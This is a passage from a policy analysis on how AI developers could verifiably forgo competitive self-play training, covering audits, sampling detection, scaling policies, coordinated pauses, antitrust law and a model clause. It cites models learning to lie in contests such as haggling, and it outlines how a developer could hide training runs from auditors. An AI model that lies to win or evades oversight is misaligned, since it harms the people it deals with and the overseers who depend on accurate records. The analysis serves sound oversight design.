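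Anthropic's rules for external review would suit this purpose well. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. It receives the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. It also judges whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's.

However, the policy makes this review automatic only when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions leave out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Anthropic's executives or governing bodies decide whether the redactions are that serious. One of those bodies, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report. A claim about competitive training would not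 trigger a review by itself, so an abstaining developer would have to promise one separately.

An audit goes further because the auditor chooses what to examine. The auditor would first check the reward code for every environment, looking for any reward that rises when another party does worse. They would then confirm from the logs which environments ran and trace the source of each imitation dataset. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including training that conflicts with Claude's constitution. Similar logs would give an auditor much of what they need.

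Nobody could read every training episode, but a random sample can show a lot. If contests make up a share $q$ of all episodes and the auditor reads $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one contest is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With 300 episodes, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding a contest if contests make up 1% of all episodes. If they make up only 0.02%, the same as the compute share of Alder's lapse, the chance is about 6%, and the auditor would need roughly 15,000 episodes to raise it to 95%. A language model could read that many, with people checking whatever it flagged. Searching the reward code would probably find a small lapse more quickly.

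Even a thorough audit could miss a deliberate breach. A self-play run the size of GameSmith's would use only 0.02% of Alder's RL compute. An auditor could compare the logged runs with the total use of the company's computers, but crashes and abandoned jobs could easily hide a gap that small. If the developer rented computers elsewhere, there would be no gap. The auditor's best remaining chance would be to find that Alder's training data included recordings of the winning model with no credible source.

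A review limited to reward code and imitation data should take less than the roughly 27 person-weeks METR spent assessing Anthropic. An abstaining developer could sensibly start with such a review, adding a sample of logs to confirm that the code it showed the reviewer was the code that ran. This would catch most honest mistakes. To deceive the reviewer, the developer would have to hide both a training run and the source of its data from its own staff, which is much harder than leaving a paragraph out of a system card.

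## Making a commitment that rivals can join

A developer that can prove it forgoes competitive training still has to decide how long to commit to this and whether the commitment should depend on what its rivals do. If the commitment has no exit conditions, the developer may break it the first time it falls behind, but too many exit conditions give rivals little reason to respond.

### Four forms of promise

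An unconditional promise binds a developer whatever its rivals do. A time-limited promise does too, but only until a set date. A competitor-contingent commitment binds a developer only if its rivals meet a stated condition. In a joint promise, several developers accept the same rule together.

| Form | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "We will never use competitive training." | Rivals know what to expect | The developer must keep it or break it, however far behind it falls |
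| Time-limited | "We will not use it in 2027." | The developer can estimate the most it could lose | Rivals can wait for it to end |
| Competitor-contingent | "We will not use it if our closest rivals don't." | Rivals gain something by joining | Everyone may wait for someone else |
| Joint | "The four of us will not use it." | Members don't lose ground to one another | It may break antitrust law |

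Anthropic limited its delay in pretraining its next model to six weeks. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, also proposed a time-limited pause, asking every lab to stop for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

The wording of a commitment that depends on what competitors do can determine whether any developer ever abstains from competitive training. If two developers each promise to abstain once the other does, both can keep using the method forever without breaking their promises. If each instead abstains now and promises to continue unless the other fails to match it within a year, neither has to wait for the other. The risk of going first is limited, because a developer whose rival doesn't follow loses only a year of the method's benefits.

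### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, looked close to an unconditional promise. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it still promises to maintain its existing protections against the theft of its models, but it now treats protection against hackers working for states as a recommendation for the whole industry.

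Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the change that the old thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available by the time longer studies finished. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and it doubted that a company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

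*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A developer that promised to give up competitive training only if its own tests found harm would have a similar incentive to run weak tests.

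Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how firm the promise was. On the text alone, the promise it withdrew had always been conditional. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and many people took this as binding. Critics complained that Anthropic had made the promise look firmer than it was, and Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression.

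Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the update more positively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An abstaining developer can avoid some of this trouble by stating the terms for ending its commitment as prominently as the commitment.

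The history also contains some of the best evidence that rivals copy one another. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done so. But publishing a framework requires a company to give up much less than forgoing a useful training method does, so this is weak evidence of how many would copy abstention.

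### What developers promise to do if rivals act

Anthropic now sets out the commitments that depend on its competitors' actions in an appendix with three scenarios. Two of the scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

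| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does |
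| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard significantly reduces a priority risk, and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A rival that gave up competitive training could try to use Anthropic's commitment on better safeguards, which doesn't depend on a capability threshold. The rival would have to show that competitive training added substantially to a risk Anthropic prioritizes, and that Anthropic could abstain without losing much more capability than the rival did. An abstaining developer therefore has good reason to publish both its honesty tests and its ablation.

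Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would have strong safety measures. A team in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues is most tempted to cut its precautions in this situation. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but a rival can't rely on that.

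Anthropic also has rules for marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own model adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose. Every developer can make this argument truthfully while the industry remains dangerous. Suppose three developers use the same method, and there is a 10% chance it has a flaw that would make any one of their models cause a catastrophe. Each can point out that stopping alone would leave the risk at 10%, even though it would fall to zero if all three stopped.

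If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These requirements make the argument easier to criticize, but Anthropic can still act on it.

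In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment and assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so the clause may change.

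In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, since they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

OpenAI's clause starts from a strict standard and allows the company to lower it. Anthropic's old policy also worked this way, but its new one starts from a lower standard and commits the company to raising it if rivals do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. For abstention, starting strict is better because at least one company then abstains. OpenAI's conditions would also be a reasonable minimum for ending the commitment: the company would confirm that rivals use the method, announce its decision, assess the effect on total risk and stay more careful than its rivals.

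### Coordinated pausing for one method

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers pause together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a legal analysis published by Lawfare, summarizes its five steps. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses work on it. The other developers are then notified and pause work on similar models. Developers investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

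The steps can be adapted to competitive training:

1. Each developer runs the honesty experiment proposed earlier, comparing contests with substitute training.
2. If the contests add more harm than an agreed limit, the developer stops using contests of that kind.
3. It notifies the other developers, and they stop too.
4. They look for the cause, such as a reward for persuasion that would do the same harm without an opponent.
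5. They resume once a revised version of the training stays below the limit.

This version is much milder than the original because developers can keep training and releasing models throughout. But it needs a definition of "contests of that kind". If one developer's model learns to lie while haggling with simulated customers, other developers should probably stop training on haggling, but it's unclear whether they should also stop training on poker. The notice could also reveal how a company trains its models. A shared auditor could pass on only the category, such as "bargaining with simulated people", and keep the rest confidential.

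### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se, without considering the justification. A joint pause could fall into this category because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

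Felstead argues that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to one another. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because they have no agreement. A formal pact is the riskiest design. A scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor is easier to defend, but a failed test at one company would still stop work at another. Verification, penalties for cheating and other features that make a pact effective would also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

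A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would make buildings and other works less safe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the industry, but a company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

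A joint rule against one training method should be easier to defend than a pause, because it looks more like a safety standard and doesn't limit how many models a company can build or sell. But a plaintiff could argue that the companies had agreed to make worse products, and the size of the alignment tax would become evidence in the case. This legal risk is real, as the lawsuit filed in September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google shows.

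Commitments that depend on what rivals do also carry some legal risk. If a developer publicly offers to abstain as long as its rivals do, and three rivals publish matching promises, a plaintiff could describe the four statements as an offer and its acceptance. A developer would be safer publishing its own rule with its own reasons, and having its lawyers check any condition that mentions rivals.

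Rivals can also copy a practice without any agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. Still, an abstaining developer could use the same method with little effort.

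### Asking governments for a rule

Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with anyone. US law also generally protects competitors that jointly ask the government for a rule.

AI company employees made such a request in the Pacing the Frontier letter of July 28, 2026, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. The letter doesn't bind the signatories' employers, and it concerns the speed of development more than the choice of training method. It is relevant to abstention mostly because inspectors with enough access to check how fast a company is moving might also be able to check what it rewards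 in training.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading company have embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has since begun working with such evaluators. They are meant to assess training pipelines as well as finished models, so they could look for prohibited competitive training. Amodei also called for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

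Amodei's November essay turned these ideas into five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Two of them could reveal competitive training by requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model and to accept embedded evaluators. The others, which concern what models can do and how fast they improve, include mandatory testing, with government power to block dangerous models, and a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

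Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading developer that proposed a ban on competitive training would also be suspected of self-interest, because it might already have used the method to build its lead, or have found that its own models gained little from it. It could reduce this suspicion by disclosing its past use of the method and publishing its ablation.

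Siddiqui (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the safety check.

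One measure OpenAI suggests for these thresholds is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a poor way to detect competitive training, which aims to make a model better at winning rather than at predicting text, so a rule about training methods has to refer to the methods themselves.

By early December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

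Those powers mainly concern models and their capabilities, but some could apply indirectly to training methods. Evaluators inside a company could read its reward code, and a regulator deciding whether to approve a model could ask how the developer trained it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act called for model cards and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Either could include a question about opponents. But a law that only required disclosure would not protect companies that then agreed to abstain. To protect them, the law would have to require abstention or at least authorize the agreement.

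### Who has to take part

Nobody can get every developer to abstain from competitive training, because the software for self-play is public and small runs are cheap. A single research group could therefore end a commitment that depended on everyone abstaining.

The important companies to include are those that would gain the influence an abstainer loses. In the earlier example, a developer with 30% of the influence abstained alone and lost six points, a fifth of its share, and total risk rose slightly. Suppose rivals with another 40% join it and cut their risk by the same one percentage point. The group has 70% of the influence and, before the cut, an average risk of about 12.9%. If 90% of the lost influence would have gone to companies now in the group, the group loses a fiftieth of its influence, or 1.4 points. If the outsiders' risk is 15%, total risk falls by about 0.66 percentage points.

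Even if the outsiders' risk is 50%, as in the pessimistic view of China, total risk still falls by about 0.0017, but the group could lose only about 1.8 points before abstaining did more harm than good. The commitment can therefore start without Chinese developers if they are well behind and few customers would switch to them. If one of them catches up, its participation becomes much more important.

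To address Chinese competition, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips, blocks on China's remote use of data centres and a crackdown on distillation. These measures might slow large-scale self-play in China but wouldn't prevent small runs. If American companies forgo competitive training, that also can't protect people who use a competitively trained open-weight model, which anyone can download.

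Open models create a loophole for the abstaining developer too. The third clause proposed earlier bans imitating a model that the developer *itself* rewarded for beating others, but not one that another company trained this way and released openly. By imitating such a model, a developer could get much of the benefit of competitive training, and perhaps the dishonesty, without running any contests.

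The more rivals that must join for a commitment to hold, the less likely it is to hold. If each of six rivals independently had an 80% chance of joining, there would be a 26% chance that all six joined. With three rivals, there would be a 51% chance that all three joined and a 90% chance that at least two did.

### A model clause

Anthropic's policy doesn't mention self-play or competitive training, so a developer that forgoes such training can't borrow wording from it. OpenAI openly trains GPT-Red competitively but doesn't release that model. The closest precedent for a commitment to forgo competitive training is several developers' promise not to reward or penalize a model's reasoning.

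In the clause below, the developer promises to abstain from competitive training for a year whatever its rivals do, and to keep abstaining after that if enough of them have joined.

> 1. **Scope.** We will not reward a general-purpose model for making another model, a copy of itself or a simulated person fail or lose. We will not train it to imitate any model that we know or have good reason to believe was rewarded this way. We may train a separate attacker that we never release, and train our models to resist it.
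>
> 2. **Trigger.** The rule applies to all our training from January 1, 2027, whatever other developers do. From January 1, 2028, we may end it if fewer than two of our three closest rivals match it.
>
> 3. **Evidence required of rivals.** Our closest rivals are the three other developers whose models score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rival matches this rule if it has published one at least as strict and an independent reviewer, after reading its reward code and checking the sources of its imitation data, has publicly confirmed within the past year that it followed its rule.
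>
> 4. **Exit.** We may also end the rule at any time if an independent reviewer confirms that it has lowered our best model's score on the index by more than four points. We will publish our reasons at least 90 days before we resume competitive training. We will give the same notice before changing this clause.
>
> 5. **Review date.** Our board and an outside reviewer will publish a joint review by October 1 each year. If they do not, the rule stays in force.

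The commitment's scope can fail because developers of open models often don't disclose what they rewarded. An abstaining developer that wants to imitate such a model has a reason not to find out. Rivals may also interpret the same words differently in borderline cases, such as Alder's haggling with a simulated seller. A shared list of such cases would help.

The start date allows the developer a last burst of self-play in December 2026. It could then keep training the same model in 2027 without breaking the rule, since continuing from a model's existing parameters isn't imitation. To be believed, the developer should disclose any competitive training its starting model has had. Rivals can also use the method throughout 2027 and decide at the end whether to join. If the method adds one index point a year, the developer that went first loses about 0.9 months, which may be an acceptable loss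 for showing that it is serious.

The evidence may identify the wrong rivals, because a public index can't include a model that a company has kept secret. A developer in another country may also refuse to admit a reviewer whom the others trust. The clause still works if one developer refuses, but not if two do. With yearly reviews, a developer could also cheat for up to a year before anyone notices. If competitive training adds one index point a year, that developer gains at most one point. If it adds four, the developer could gain as much as the clause allows an honest developer to lose. Reviews therefore need to be more frequent if competitive training turns out to be more useful.

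Reviewers could work faster if companies already kept suitable records for other reasons. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. A line in each document about opponents and rewards would give a reviewer a starting point. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so some companies may soon have a suitable reviewer under contract.

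The exit terms depend on an ablation that the developer runs itself, so a developer that wants to leave can exaggerate its loss by neglecting the substitute. The reviewer should therefore approve the design before the experiment starts. The four-point limit comes from the earlier estimate that a developer could fall about 3.4 months behind before abstaining raised total risk. If influence is twice as sensitive to delay as that estimate assumes, the limit should be two points. If the developer publishes the limit, rivals also learn how far ahead they have to get before it leaves the commitment.

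Ninety days' notice means little if the company can change its policy without warning. Anthropic, for example, only has to publish changes to its policy by the day they take effect. The model clause therefore requires notice of changes to itself. A board determined to leave could still break that promise, but it would have to do so in public.

A developer could neglect the review. If the rule stays in force by default, the developer can't abandon it just by missing a deadline. But the rule could then stay formally in force for years while nobody checked the training, and rivals would be right to stop treating it as evidence.
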